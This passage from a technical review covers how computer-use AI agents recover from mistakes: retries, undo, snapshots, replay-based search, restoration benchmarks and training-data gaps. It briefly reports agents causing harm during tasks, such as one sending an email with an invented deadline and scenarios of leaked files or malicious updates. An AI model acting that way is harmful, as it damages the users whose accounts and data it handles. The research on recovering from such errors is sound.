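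The better the agent, the worse this becomes, because there are fewer failures to find and more good steps to flag by mistake.

| Failed steps per 100 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 8% |

Needless repairs take time and can introduce errors, such as undoing correct work or placing an order twice. If each repair takes four steps, the 9.5 false alarms in the example add 38 steps to every 100. Suppose the agent successfully repairs half of the failures that the check catches, or 2.25 per 100 steps. If more than 24% of the needless repairs introduce an error, the agent ends up with more errors than it would have had without the check.

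Using Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a critic lowered an agent's success rate on AndroidWorld, and using GPT-4o-mini as a critic lowered GPT-4o's on WebArena. The critics may have rejected good actions, but neither experiment's results show how often this happened, so other bad advice could also be responsible.

A second check can filter the alarms before the agent acts on them. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 4.05 real alarms and 0.95 false ones per 100 steps, so 81% of the remaining alarms are real. However, the two checks together miss nearly one failure per 100 steps, up from 0.5 with the first check alone. Two models that look at the same misleading screenshot won't make independent mistakes. Reading the file after a suspicious screenshot is much closer to an independent check.

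How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the action. Stopping ten times unnecessarily is worthwhile if it prevents one mistaken payment, but not if it prevents one mistaken scroll. The reviewing model in *OS-Themis* (2026) has to label each concern as a "blocker" or a "warning" and name the evidence that would settle it, such as whether a list became shorter by exactly one item. Its instructions require at least one concern even when it is confident that all is well, so an agent that treated every warning as a failure would never stop making repairs. Checking the list again takes one step and does no harm, but repeating the deletion might remove the wrong item.

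## Retrying, undoing and returning to an earlier state

An agent that notices a failed step can retry it, repair the damage from the current state, or return to a state before the mistake. The available methods differ in the resources they use and in what they leave unrepaired.

| Method | Steps | Cost | What it requires | What it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | wait, then repeat the action | one action per attempt | a temporary fault and an action that is safe to repeat | a first attempt that took effect unnoticed |
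| Forward repair | correct the mistake and everything that depended on it | grows with the number of consequences | knowing what went wrong and what it affected | anything other people have already read or acted on |
| Undo or browser back | press "Undo" or "Back" until the earlier state returns | about one action per step | a program that keeps a history | data saved on a website, sent messages |
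| Snapshot | restore a saved copy of the files and running programs | storage, and a short pause per copy | control of the machine, and a copy from before the mistake | emails, orders and other changes on remote services |
| Reset and action replay | restart, then repeat the recorded actions up to a chosen point | a reset plus every repeated action | a starting state that software can restore, and actions that always have the same effect | remote changes, which the replay may duplicate |
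| The model's own way back | work out which clicks restore the earlier state, then make them | a few actions and model calls | a model that can tell what has changed | changes it overlooks or that the interface can't reverse |

### An order whose confirmation page times out

Retrying is the easiest response and works well when the fault is temporary. In the test by Bai and colleagues in which 35% of clicks did nothing, three attempts in a row would all fail only about 4% of the time (0.35³). Other faults don't go away. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises retrying after a brief outage or when a service is overloaded, but not after a failed login, an invalid input or a denied permission.

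A timeout during a purchase fits neither group. Suppose an agent clicks "Place order" for a printer and the confirmation page never loads. The agent sees the same blank page in each of three cases.

| What happened | If the agent clicks again | If the agent checks the order history |
|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | one printer | finds no order, submits again, one printer |
| The shop recorded the order | possibly two printers | finds the order and stops, one printer |
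| The shop is still processing it | possibly two printers | finds no order yet, so it has to wait and check again |

Because of the last case, an empty order history in the first few seconds is weak evidence that the order failed. The agent should wait, look again, perhaps search for a confirmation email, and resubmit only if it still finds no order. *Most AI Agent Tool Failures Should Not Be Retried*, a blog post by the vendor Aident, gives the same advice for any request to create, send, charge or publish something, which is to check after a timeout whether the request went through before trying again. Refreshing the page is no substitute for this check because refreshing after submitting a form can submit it a second time, although refreshing helped GPT-4o in experiments by Kara and colleagues.

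A unique request identifier lets the agent retry in all three cases without ordering a second printer. Software creates the identifier for the purchase before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. The shop stores the identifier with the order. If another request arrives with the same identifier, the shop returns the existing order instead of creating a new one.

But the shop has to support this. An agent that works with the mouse can't attach a number to a click, so the checkout page has to contain one. If the agent goes back and opens a fresh checkout page, it will probably get a new number, which removes the protection. tianpan.co's *Agent Idempotency* (2026) describes two more limits. Payment services typically keep these identifiers for only 24 hours, while an agent's task can last for days. A model may also take a different route the second time. If it tries to book a flight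 with one airline and then with another, neither airline can recognise that the two requests are related.

### Repairing forwards and pressing undo

Forward repair keeps the good work the agent has done since the mistake. Suppose an agent misreads a budget at step 12 and notices at step 60. It can correct the figure wherever it appears and keep everything else, whereas going back to step 11 would discard all the work since then. But the agent has to find everything the wrong figure affected, and Hu and colleagues found that agents often repaired only part of it. Forward repair therefore suits mistakes with few consequences, and going back becomes more attractive as the consequences spread.

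The undo command is quick, but it reverses the latest edits first, so undoing a bad edit also removes any good edits made after it. Many programs also clear their undo history when they close. A browser's "Back" button returns to an earlier page, but the website keeps whatever the agent saved there, and a half-completed form may come back empty. Most desktop work has no such button. Bang and colleagues count only about 13% of OSWorld tasks as web tasks.

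### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of a computer's state. If it includes the memory of running programs, restoring it also brings back unsaved documents and open windows. Restoring a snapshot does not undo changes the agent made outside the computer. For example, if an agent updates a remote customer database and writes a report about the update, restoring the computer removes the report but leaves the database changed.

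In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to restore local and remote state together. Their system runs the agent's local tools in an isolated container and saves the container's files and processes between tool calls. For remote services, it prepares compensating actions, which cancel earlier operations. For instance, before the agent changes a database row, the system copies the old values. To return to an earlier state, it stops the container, runs the compensating actions in reverse order, and restores the files and then the processes.

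The system rejects any remote request that it has no way to cancel. This lets it restore the earlier state, but would also rule out tasks that require sending an email. The prototype covers only database commands sent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and remote services. If a computer-use agent changed the same database by clicking in a web page, the prototype would have no record of the request. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else is using the agent's part of the database. Otherwise, restoring the old values could overwrite another user's later edit.

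Within these limits, snapshots added only 1–3% to completion times in system and database administration, partly because the software can take them while the model works out its next action. The software also copies only the memory that has changed, which made snapshots ten times faster than full copies in one test. An agent playing a Mario game scored 15 times as many points when it could retry from saved positions. Retrying is unusually effective in a game, so this result is no reason to expect a similar gain in office work.

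Guo and colleagues compare their approach with nine earlier ones. Four of these restore files and processes but not remote services, and another three can cancel some remote effects but not restore running programs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found rollback of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

Restoring a snapshot can also cause an agent to pay twice. Suppose the software saves the computer's state, the agent pays an invoice, and the software then restores the saved state because of a later mistake. If the agent's history is restored too, the agent will pay again. An ordinary program would repeat exactly the same request, which the payment service could recognise as a duplicate. A language model usually words the request slightly differently, for example with another reference text, so the service treats it as new. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026),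 in *ACRFence*, demonstrated this in a small experiment and found developers of several agent frameworks reporting the same problem. The paper also describes agents reusing a credential that was already used up before the restore. Its proposed remedy is to record irreversible effects outside the snapshot, so that the software can return the recorded result instead of sending the payment again.

Guo and colleagues keep the agent's history after a restore for a related reason. Without it, the agent might repeat the mistake. Their system also adds a note describing the restored state and what happened in earlier attempts from it, because the agent might otherwise assume that files from the abandoned attempt still exist.

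Somebody also has to choose which snapshot to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically perfect snapshot can contain a document that has already failed a check, or a plan based on outdated assumptions. The most recent snapshot is therefore often a bad choice. In the long workflows of Hu and colleagues, the median error took 17 steps to become visible, so a snapshot from five steps before an error appeared would usually have contained it.

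### Resetting and replaying recorded actions

Without a saved snapshot, software can rebuild an earlier state by replaying the actions that led to it, as Hu and colleagues did to set up their test cases. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) used replay to let web agents explore several routes. Its method was the first tree search to improve language-model agents on realistic web tasks.

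The search keeps a list of states that the agent could explore. At each round, it takes the state with the highest score, returns to it, and has a model estimate from the screenshots how likely the agent is to complete the task from there:

vₚ = f(I, o₁, …, oₚ), a number between 0 and 1

Here I is the instruction and o₁ to oₚ are the observations up to that state. The model then proposes up to five actions. The software tries each action, adds the resulting state to the list, and temporarily gives it the score of the state it came from. Scoring new states immediately would require more moves back and forth between states. The search ends when a state scores above a threshold or after 20 states, and the agent continues from the highest-scoring state.

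With at most five actions per task, search raised GPT-4o's success rate on VisualWebArena from 18.9% to 26.4%. Without search, GPT-4o reached only 19.8% when allowed 30 actions, so exploring alternatives helped far more than a longer run. On WebArena, GPT-4o with search reached 19.2%, a relative gain of 28%.

Replay takes longer as runs grow, because returning to step 40 means a reset and 40 actions. *Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shortens it by loading the closest saved web address and repeating only the actions after it. If the last new address before step 40 was reached at step 37, the software repeats three actions. Loading the address without repeating those actions would be faster, but would lose form entries and open tabs. The system also records which actions it has tried on each page, and follows some links in the background. It completed 35.8% of WebArena tasks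 and took up to 40.4% less time than earlier methods.

*WebOperator* (2025) later reached 54.6% on the same benchmark, also with GPT-4o and with a limit of 20 search steps. It added safeguards for backtracking but also changed the search in other ways, so the gain doesn't show how much those safeguards contributed.

Replay also depends on the same actions having the same effects. Bang and colleagues replayed successful runs three times each on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, and kept the 64.4% of test cases in which all three replays succeeded. These runs used isolated test machines that software could reset, so replay would probably succeed less often on real websites. A reset also doesn't cancel a purchase already made on a real website, so replaying a sequence that includes "Place order" places a second order.

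### Going back one step or several

An agent can also look for its own way back through the interface. The simplest version goes back one step whenever a check fails. In *BacktrackAgent*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model that proposes a phone action, tries it and examines the resulting page. A simple rule rejects actions that changed nothing, and a trained judge model rejects those that don't help with the task. After a rejection, the agent returns to the previous page and proposes another action.

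This raised the success rate on Mobile3M, a collection of recorded app pages, from 48.46% to 54.11%, but roughly halved the agent's speed. Most of the gain depended on showing the judge the real result. When the judge was shown only the old page with the proposed click marked, the gain fell from 5.65 points to 0.70.

The agent corrected few of its errors. Of every 100 actions, about 19.5 were wrong. The check flagged 8.5 of those, and the agent corrected 2.4. The check also flagged 2.8 correct actions, and the agent changed 0.8 of them to wrong ones. The net improvement was therefore about 1.6 actions per 100, which still helps noticeably in a task of ten steps.

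Going back was easy in this experiment because the software only had to look up the previous page in the collection. In a live app, the agent would have to find a "Back" button, which might not reverse the action.

Going back one step is also often not enough. Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *BEAP-Agent* that by the time their agent recognised an error, the cause usually lay several steps back. Their system uses GPT-4o to plan and monitor the task and UI-TARS-1.5-7B to carry out the actions. When the monitor decides that a route has failed, UI-TARS generates actions to return to an earlier page, and the monitor checks whether the system has reached that page. If so, the system records the failed route and makes a new plan that avoids it.

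In Lu and colleagues' tests on OSWorld, the agent went back to an earlier state in 35.8% of tasks. Attempts to go back succeeded 65.5% of the time and took 2.72 steps on average. Overall task success was 28.2% with this ability and 26.3% without it, a difference of about seven tasks out of 369. Agents' scores vary more than that between identical runs, so the gain is weak evidence that going back helps. The 65.5% figure may also be too high, because the monitor uses the screen to check whether the agent has returned to the earlier state and would miss hidden changes.

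### Testing whether the agent really went back

Bang and colleagues built a test called RETRACE to check whether an agent has restored an earlier state. It treats two states as equivalent if the same later actions lead to the same outcome. The agent passes if the actions recorded after the original state still complete the task and the screen matches the original.

Suppose an agent has to format a presentation and does so successfully in 12 steps. RETRACE tests a return to the state after step 6 as follows:

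1. Software resets the computer and repeats steps 1 to 6.
2. The same model, now with instructions to push the run off course, takes a wrong action, such as changing a font on another slide.
3. The tested agent gets a limited number of steps to act.
4. Software compares the screen with the one after step 6, then repeats steps 7 to 12 and runs the benchmark's check on the finished presentation.

If the agent closes the font menu but leaves the wrong font in place, the screen may match even though the final check fails. The short version of the test uses one wrong action, or two for GPT-5.4 because it tends to start by taking a screenshot. The long version uses up to five wrong actions.

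The test can still miss damage that doesn't affect the task. If the disturbance deleted a photo in another folder, steps 7 to 12 would still work. The screen comparison requires a similarity of 0.99, so a changed clock or a new notification may make it reject a good restoration.

Twelve people judged cases in which RETRACE disagreed with simpler methods. They sided with RETRACE in 82% of its disagreements with a version that skipped the screen comparison, and in 63% of those with a version that compared only the screens. When RETRACE disagreed with GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, they sided with RETRACE in 54% of 50 cases, close to the 50% expected by chance.

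### Agents that go back only when told to

Bang and colleagues tested five models in two ways. In implicit recovery, the agent continues its task from the disturbed state, and the test measures whether it restores the earlier state on its own. In explicit recovery, the agent receives an instruction to restore the earlier state and a screenshot of it. Explicit instruction raised the restoration rate by 17.86 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B gained the most. EvoCUA-32B, which has extra training on computer tasks, restored fewer than 1% of states on its own.

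Bang and colleagues conclude that general models can recover but rarely do. The gain from the instruction supports this, but the implicit rates are low partly because of how the test defines success. An agent that corrects the wrong font and moves on has recovered by ordinary standards, but RETRACE counts this as a failure because the screen no longer matches the one after step 6.

Giving the agents more steps makes this visible. The table shows implicit restoration rates on OSWorld, averaged over three sets of cases.

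| Model | At most 2 steps | At most 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Claude's rate of returning to an earlier state fell by three quarters with more steps, although extra steps should make returning easier. Claude most likely reversed the disturbance and then continued with the task, as it should. The implicit figures therefore show that agents rarely stop at the earlier state, but not that they rarely recover.

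The explicit results don't have this problem, since the agent knows where to stop, but even then no model restored every state. In a check of four settings, EvoCUA-32B restored at most 4.4% of states after short disturbances and 4.8–20.6% after long ones. UI-TARS-1.5-7B restored 27–32% after short ones, so extra training on computer tasks doesn't always remove the ability to restore states.

### Whether going back helps to finish the task

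When an earlier state can be restored perfectly, returning to it is more efficient than starting again. Bang and colleagues took 83 failed OSWorld runs by EvoCUA-32B and used action replay to return the agent to different points. The agent then had five attempts from each point. Starting from any of the earlier states, even one chosen at random from before the error, worked better than starting from the beginning, especially with only one or two attempts. The difference shrank with more attempts because repeated restarts also have more chances to succeed.

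The agents then had to do everything without replay. Two detectors used the model Qwen3.6-Plus, one to watch for errors and the other to choose the point to return to. The tested model had up to ten steps to reach that point before it continued the task. The table gives each success rate with its spread between runs, based on three runs per condition in the first four rows and two in the others. The first four rows differ in the information Qwen3.5-9B received about how it had reached the earlier state. The remaining rows all use a written summary.

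| Model | Without going back | With going back | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, history up to the earlier state | 39.38 ± 1.17 | 44.26 ± 1.90 | +4.88 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, summary | 39.38 ± 1.17 | 41.06 ± 3.05 | +1.68 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, history up to the error | 39.38 ± 1.17 | 40.49 ± 0.95 | +1.11 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no history | 39.38 ± 1.17 | 40.20 ± 1.84 | +0.82 | 0.7 |
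| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27 ± 0.70 | 71.81 ± 1.51 | +1.54 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, separate runs | 38.76 ± 0.64 | 41.56 ± 4.14 | +2.80 | 0.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25 ± 1.55 | 15.74 ± 0.65 | −1.51 | −1.3 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88 ± 4.39 | 51.55 ± 2.54 | −3.33 | −0.9 |

The last column isn't in the published tables. It compares each change with the variation to be expected from so few runs:

ratio = change / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

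Here s₁ and s₂ are the two spreads, assumed to be standard deviations, and n is the number of runs per condition. At the usual 5% significance level, the ratio must exceed about 2.8 with three runs per condition, or 4.3 with two, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Only the gain of 4.88 points is large enough to tell from noise, and even that gain is too small if the published spreads are standard errors. It is also the best of four variants, which makes a lucky result more likely, so it is promising but needs repeating. Bang and colleagues take the losses of UI-TARS and EvoCUA as evidence that poor recovery derails an agent, but those losses are also too small to tell from noise.

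That explanation is still plausible, because their examples show how it can happen. In one, the agent should have returned to an open font menu, but a terminal window covered it. The agent scrolled down to look for "Times New Roman" as though the menu were there. The experiment's design may have encouraged this mistake. After each attempt to go back, the software cut off the agent's history at the earlier state and told the agent that the environment had recovered, even if the attempt had failed.

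### When the old state isn't the best repair

All these methods aim to restore an earlier state, but that isn't always the right goal. If an agent posts a spreadsheet with employees' private details in a public channel of the messaging program Slack, deleting the message restores the channel, but people may already have read or downloaded the file. To repair the mistake well, the agent would also need to check who still has access, tell those affected, and send the file to the right channel.

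*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines harm recovery as getting from a harmful state to a safe one in a way that people would prefer. There may be many safe states, and the state before the harm may not be one of them. If an agent has installed an update that turns out to be malicious, it could disconnect the computer, remove the update, restore a backup, or erase the disk and replace every password. These options differ in speed, thoroughness and side effects. Restoring last night's backup would remove the malicious program but also today's work, and any passwords the attacker has copied would still be valid.

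To find out what people want, the researchers had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, and plans for dealing with the harm. Twenty people explained their choices between pairs of plans. From their answers, the researchers drew eight qualities, including speed, focus, comprehensiveness and respect for the user's choices. Another 230 people then rated 1,130 pairs of plans on these qualities and chose the plan they would want from each pair.

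People preferred fast plans that dealt narrowly with the problem. With the other ratings held equal, each extra point for speed on the five-point scale raised the odds of choosing a plan by about 29%, and each extra point for focus raised them by about 28%. Each extra point for comprehensiveness lowered the odds by about 27%. The other five qualities had no clear effect overall, but some mattered more in certain settings. In scenarios about mental health support, for example, people gave more weight to communication and the user's own choices.

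The raters may have disliked thorough plans partly because they were reading about other people's problems, and long plans are tiresome to read. Someone whose own passwords had leaked might well want the thorough version. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.15). Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, though careless or confused ratings would produce the same result.

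The researchers used the ratings to train a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to score plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten plans for each incident, the small model picked one, and Claude carried it out. In another version, GPT-4.1 compared the plans against the list of eight qualities and picked one. They tested both versions on BackBench, a set of 50 Linux desktop tasks that begin after the harm has happened, such as a leaked file or a malicious program that is still running. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps to deal with the harm.

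People watched pairs of recordings and chose the better repair. From their choices, the researchers estimate that people would prefer the version with the trained model to plain Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 67% of comparisons, and the version with GPT-4.1 to plain Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 61%. Both differences are statistically significant, but the trained model's lead over GPT-4.1 is not, and an automated judge ranked GPT-4.1 higher. Choosing among several plans clearly helped, but the benefit of training on people's preferences is less certain. A third version that picked one of the ten plans at random would have helped to separate these two effects.

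The comparisons also don't show how often the agent removed the harm, since the better of two recordings can still be a failure. In BackBench, the agent is told that something has gone wrong, but in practice it would have to discover this itself.

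## Why training data contains few errors and repairs

An agent can learn to repair mistakes from examples of repairs, but the public datasets for training computer-use agents contain few repairs. Most of their examples show someone who knows what to do, on a computer where nothing unexpected happens.

### How people record demonstrations

*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) describes how 20 annotators spent a year recording AndroidControl, a set of 15,283 demonstrations on Android phones. Each annotator chose an app, wrote a task for it, such as setting an alarm for Saturday mornings, and did it on a real phone controlled through a web page. Before each action they typed a short description of it, which the software saved with the action and the screenshot.

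*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected AgentNet, a set of 22,625 desktop tasks, by having people install a recorder on their own computers. The recorder captures video of the screen and every mouse and keyboard event. One task can produce thousands of these events, so software merges them into an average of 18.6 steps and keeps one screenshot per step. For a click, it takes the screenshot from before the mouse starts moving, because a pointer already resting on the button would reveal where to click. *CUA-Suite* (2026) objects that such sparse screenshots omit what the screen shows between actions. A notification that appears and fades while the person is typing could be missing from the screenshots.

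AgentNet took six months and about $32,000 to build, and *OS-Wizard* (2026) reports that existing datasets still rely heavily on costly human demonstrations. Recording a model instead of a person is cheaper. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, produced about 93,000 trajectories by having the model Kimi-K2.5 invent tasks, carry them out and report whether it had succeeded.

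### Where errors and interruptions get lost

Annotators who write their own instructions are unlikely to misunderstand them. AndroidControl's annotators also trained for several weeks and were told to avoid unnecessary actions, while AgentNet's could choose programs they knew. Few of these annotators would open the wrong year's tax return, as EvoCUA-32B did.

The computer is usually free of problems too. Jung and colleagues start each run on a fresh desktop. The model proposes a goal along with yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a certain spreadsheet exists and whether the screen is unlocked. For part of the dataset, the model checks these conditions under a separate prompt and replaces the goal if any fails. Replacing these goals is sensible because an agent that trains on impossible tasks may learn to invent files, but it also removes the cases in which a file is missing and the agent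 should say so.

Privacy rules keep other obstacles out of the training data. Wang and colleagues forbid annotators from recording sensitive information and reject recordings that contain it. If a site asks for a password halfway through a task, the recording is unlikely to end up in the dataset.

Even Hu et al. and Bu et al., who collect errors on purpose, switch off automatic updates and notifications to make action replay more reliable. Their training data therefore contains agents' own errors but few unexpected dialogs.

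Developers also commonly discard failed runs, because a model that imitates them may learn their mistakes. This filtering is most likely to remove the errors that go unnoticed longest. A misplaced click that the agent corrected at once can stay in the data because the run still succeeded, but a wrong figure that spoiled the final spreadsheet is removed with the rest of the failed run.

Even unfiltered data would contain few examples of rare events. If a particular dialog appears in one of every 5,000 runs, a dataset the size of AgentNet would contain it four or five times among roughly 420,000 steps. A model could mishandle the dialog every time and its average training error would barely change.

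### How one mistake leads to others

Imitation learning trains a policy to predict what an expert did next. For an agent built on a language model, training usually minimises

loss = −E[log π(a | i, h)]

where i is the instruction, h is the history including the current screenshot, and a is the expert's action. The average E runs over states that the expert reached. If the expert never opened the wrong menu, the policy gets no examples of how to leave it. An agent that opens it anyway is more likely to make another mistake there, which can take it even further from anything in its training. This difference between the states in training and the states an agent actually reaches is called distribution shift.

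Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell on how much harm this can do. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy π differs from the expert π* in a share ε of the states the expert reaches. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

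At each of the T steps, the agent has at most an ε chance of leaving the expert's path for the first time. Once it leaves, it could get every remaining step wrong, and at most T steps remain. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most T × ε × T = T²ε, which can grow with the square of the task's length.

The paper cites an example by Kääriäinen in which this happens. It amounts to a model predicting a series of yes-or-no values, each from the one before. After one mistake, all later values are wrong until another mistake happens to flip them back. The expected number of wrong values is

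T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

The table uses an error rate of 0.1% and the two task lengths from the calculation of success over long runs.

| Steps | Expected mistakes if none led to others | Expected mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.9 |
| 318 | 0.32 | 41.5 | 101 |

In the example, a task about ten times as long has about 90 times as many mistakes. Real agents do better than this, since Duan and colleagues found that agents repaired about half of their errors. The quadratic growth is a worst case, and an agent that can return to familiar states avoids much of it.

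Ordinary training may weaken a model's ability to recognise that an action has failed. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) showed models two consecutive screenshots and asked whether an action had achieved a stated purpose. InternVL2.5-8B, a small general model, recognised 51.07% of the failures and 74.46% of the successes. After standard training on interfaces, it was much more likely to judge that an action had worked, and it recognised only 21.55% of the failures but 94.36% of the successes.

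That training consisted of finding elements, describing screens, reading text and answering questions, so the experiment doesn't show how training on successful demonstrations affects a model. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on trajectories that only move forward may similarly affect an agent's ability to go back.

### Labelling the states that the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects examples from the learner's own runs:

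1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples, train a new policy and return to step 2.

If the learner opens the Help menu by mistake, the expert says to close it, an action that a clean demonstration would never contain. After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

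With enough rounds, some policy in the series satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′ + a constant

Here ε′ is the average error of the best single policy on all the states from the learner's runs, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T².

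Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. In the racing game, a human expert could demonstrate how to steer back from the edge of the track.

### When the expert can't repair the mistake either

Closing a wrong menu takes one or two steps, so u is small for that mistake. It is much larger for an email with an invented deadline, like the one GPT-5.5 sent. If the email makes the task impossible, even an expert who takes over can't complete it, and every remaining step may count as a loss. In the worst case u grows with T, so uTε′ again grows with the square of the task's length, and the guarantee still holds but is no longer better than the one for ordinary imitation.

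Lasting effects also make the expert's labels less reliable. DAgger assumes that the expert can name the right action for the learner's current state. If a purchase ends on a blank confirmation page, the screenshot alone doesn't show which action is right. The annotator would need access to the stored data or the earlier steps, and labelling hundreds of half-finished workflows this way would be slow.

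Collecting a policy's own errors also requires letting it act while it is only partly trained. This is harmless in a racing game, but on a real account the policy could send messages and buy things. A test machine that can be reset avoids this harm, but it can't fully imitate services where other people are working.

Even when every action is reversible, DAgger's guarantee depends on two other assumptions that can fail. The first is that one policy can do well in all the recorded states, which is difficult if its limited history no longer includes the original mistake. The second is that the loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for large neural networks. DAgger is still a good argument for training agents in the states they actually reach, but its guarantee doesn't carry over directly to office work.

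### What the public datasets contain

Hu and colleagues compared seven public datasets with CUA-Recovery-Train, their own. A dash means that the comparison gives no figure.

| Dataset | Platform | Mean steps | Trajectories with several applications | Source of errors | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | phone | 5.5 | – | none, only successful paths | none |
| AgentTrek | web | 12.1 | – | none, only successful paths | none |
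| ScaleCUA | several | 9.0 | – | none, only successful paths | none |
| VideoAgentTrek | several | 39.3 | – | none, only successful paths | none |
| AgentNet | desktop | 18.8 | 7.2% | human mistakes | none |
| GUI-Reflection | phone | 3.8 | – | artificial errors | one step, right after the error |
| ProCUA-SFT | desktop | 29.7 | 26.1% | failures the agent reported itself | none |
| CUA-Recovery-Train | desktop | 60.0 | 67.5% | agents' own failures | checked by a verifier |

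The share of tasks that need several applications depends on how researchers count them. Wang and colleagues report that 30.6% of AgentNet's tasks need several applications or websites, more than four times the share in the table. Their figure would include comparing prices on two websites, even though that task uses only one application, the browser.

Two of the datasets contain some repairs. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept human mistakes in AgentNet. A model reflects on each step by comparing the screenshots before and after it, and marks the wrong steps. Training skips these steps but keeps them in the history, so the agent can learn from the correction without learning to make the mistake. Bu and colleagues took 10,000 steps with such reflections from AgentNet for one of their experiments.

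ProCUA-SFT also contains some repairs. In one trajectory, the shortcut for saving a draft email caused an error dialog, and the agent dismissed it and tried again. About 64% of a sample of 5,000 trajectories returned to an earlier screen at least once, but people do this in normal work too, so the figure doesn't show how many contain repairs. A failed run has only a label at the end, which doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Jung and colleagues turn every step of a trajectory into a training example, so an agent may learn the wrong click along with its repair.

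Wu and colleagues created the errors in GUI-Reflection by editing successful recordings. In one method, a model changes the instruction so that a correct step becomes a mistake. If the recording shows a tap on "Wi-Fi", for example, the new instruction might ask for the Bluetooth settings. A model then writes the reasoning and action that would correct the mistake. In the other method, the software inserts an action that has no effect, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page.

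Nobody carries out the repair on a phone. If the repair is to press "Back", the software reuses the earlier screenshot, on the assumption that "Back" restores that screen. An agent trained on these examples therefore never encounters a case where "Back" clears a half-completed form or leaves a changed setting in place.

### Mostly clicks and typing errors

Hu and colleagues estimate that execution errors make up 84.3% of root causes in AgentNet and 71.2% in GUI-Reflection, compared with 19.1% of the agent failures they labeled. They attribute AgentNet's share to its annotators, who know the goal and mostly make wrong clicks and typing errors. In GUI-Reflection, the editing methods determine which errors appear.

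The estimates come from samples of 100 trajectories per dataset, but the difference is too large for sampling error to explain. It doesn't depend much on the classification either, since counting actions that had no effect as execution errors raises the agents' share only to 31.7%.

More seriously, the comparison mixes repaired and unrepaired errors. Hu and colleagues labeled only mistakes that the agents never corrected. AgentNet consists mainly of completed tasks, so a person noticed and fixed many of its errors. Wrong clicks are easy to notice and are probably common among agents' repaired errors too. Including agents' repaired errors would make the comparison fairer and might reduce the difference.

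### Errors that show immediately

The errors in the datasets also become apparent much sooner than those in Hu and colleagues' failed runs, where the median delay was 17 steps. The delay is at most one step in AgentNet, and every artificial error in GUI-Reflection is visible immediately.

Short trajectories can't capture long delays between an error and its appearance. Half of AgentNet's trajectories have 17 steps or fewer, so they are too short to show a first-step error that appears 17 steps later. Newer datasets don't necessarily have longer trajectories; those in *OS-Wizard* average about five recorded actions.

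AgentNet's short delays partly result from how its errors were found. The checking model looks only at the screenshots around each step, so it can easily miss a wrong figure entered in the right field. AgentNet may therefore contain some long-hidden errors, but without labels, training would treat those steps as good examples and teach the agent to make the same mistakes.

Bu and colleagues had already reported both differences after comparing failures by 12 agents with AgentTrek, AgentNet and GUI-Reflection. The agreement makes the general pattern more credible, but each group was presenting its own dataset as the solution and so had a reason to emphasise the faults of existing ones.

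Data with few labeled repairs can still greatly improve an agent. Jung and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ProCUA-SFT and raised its OSWorld score from 26.3% to 45.0%. Training it on AgentNet, which has more clearly marked errors, lowered the score to between 8% and 10%. They attribute the difference to ProCUA-SFT's longer trajectories, greater keyboard use and closer match to the programs in OSWorld. On short tasks, these properties may matter more than repairs. AgentNet can still be useful, since Wang and colleagues' largest model reached 45.0% after training on it with added reasoning.

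All these comparisons cover only public data. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that the developers of the leading agents kept their training data private. *Qwen-CUA* mentions demonstrations of behaviour that agents rarely discover by themselves, which could include repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI may train on large numbers of failures and repairs, but outsiders can't check.

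## Training agents on failures and repairs

Ordinary demonstrations don't give an agent practice with failure. Developers can provide it by collecting examples of repairs and training the agent to imitate them, or by letting the agent attempt tasks many times and rewarding it when it succeeds. Nearly all the published evidence on these methods comes from small open models.

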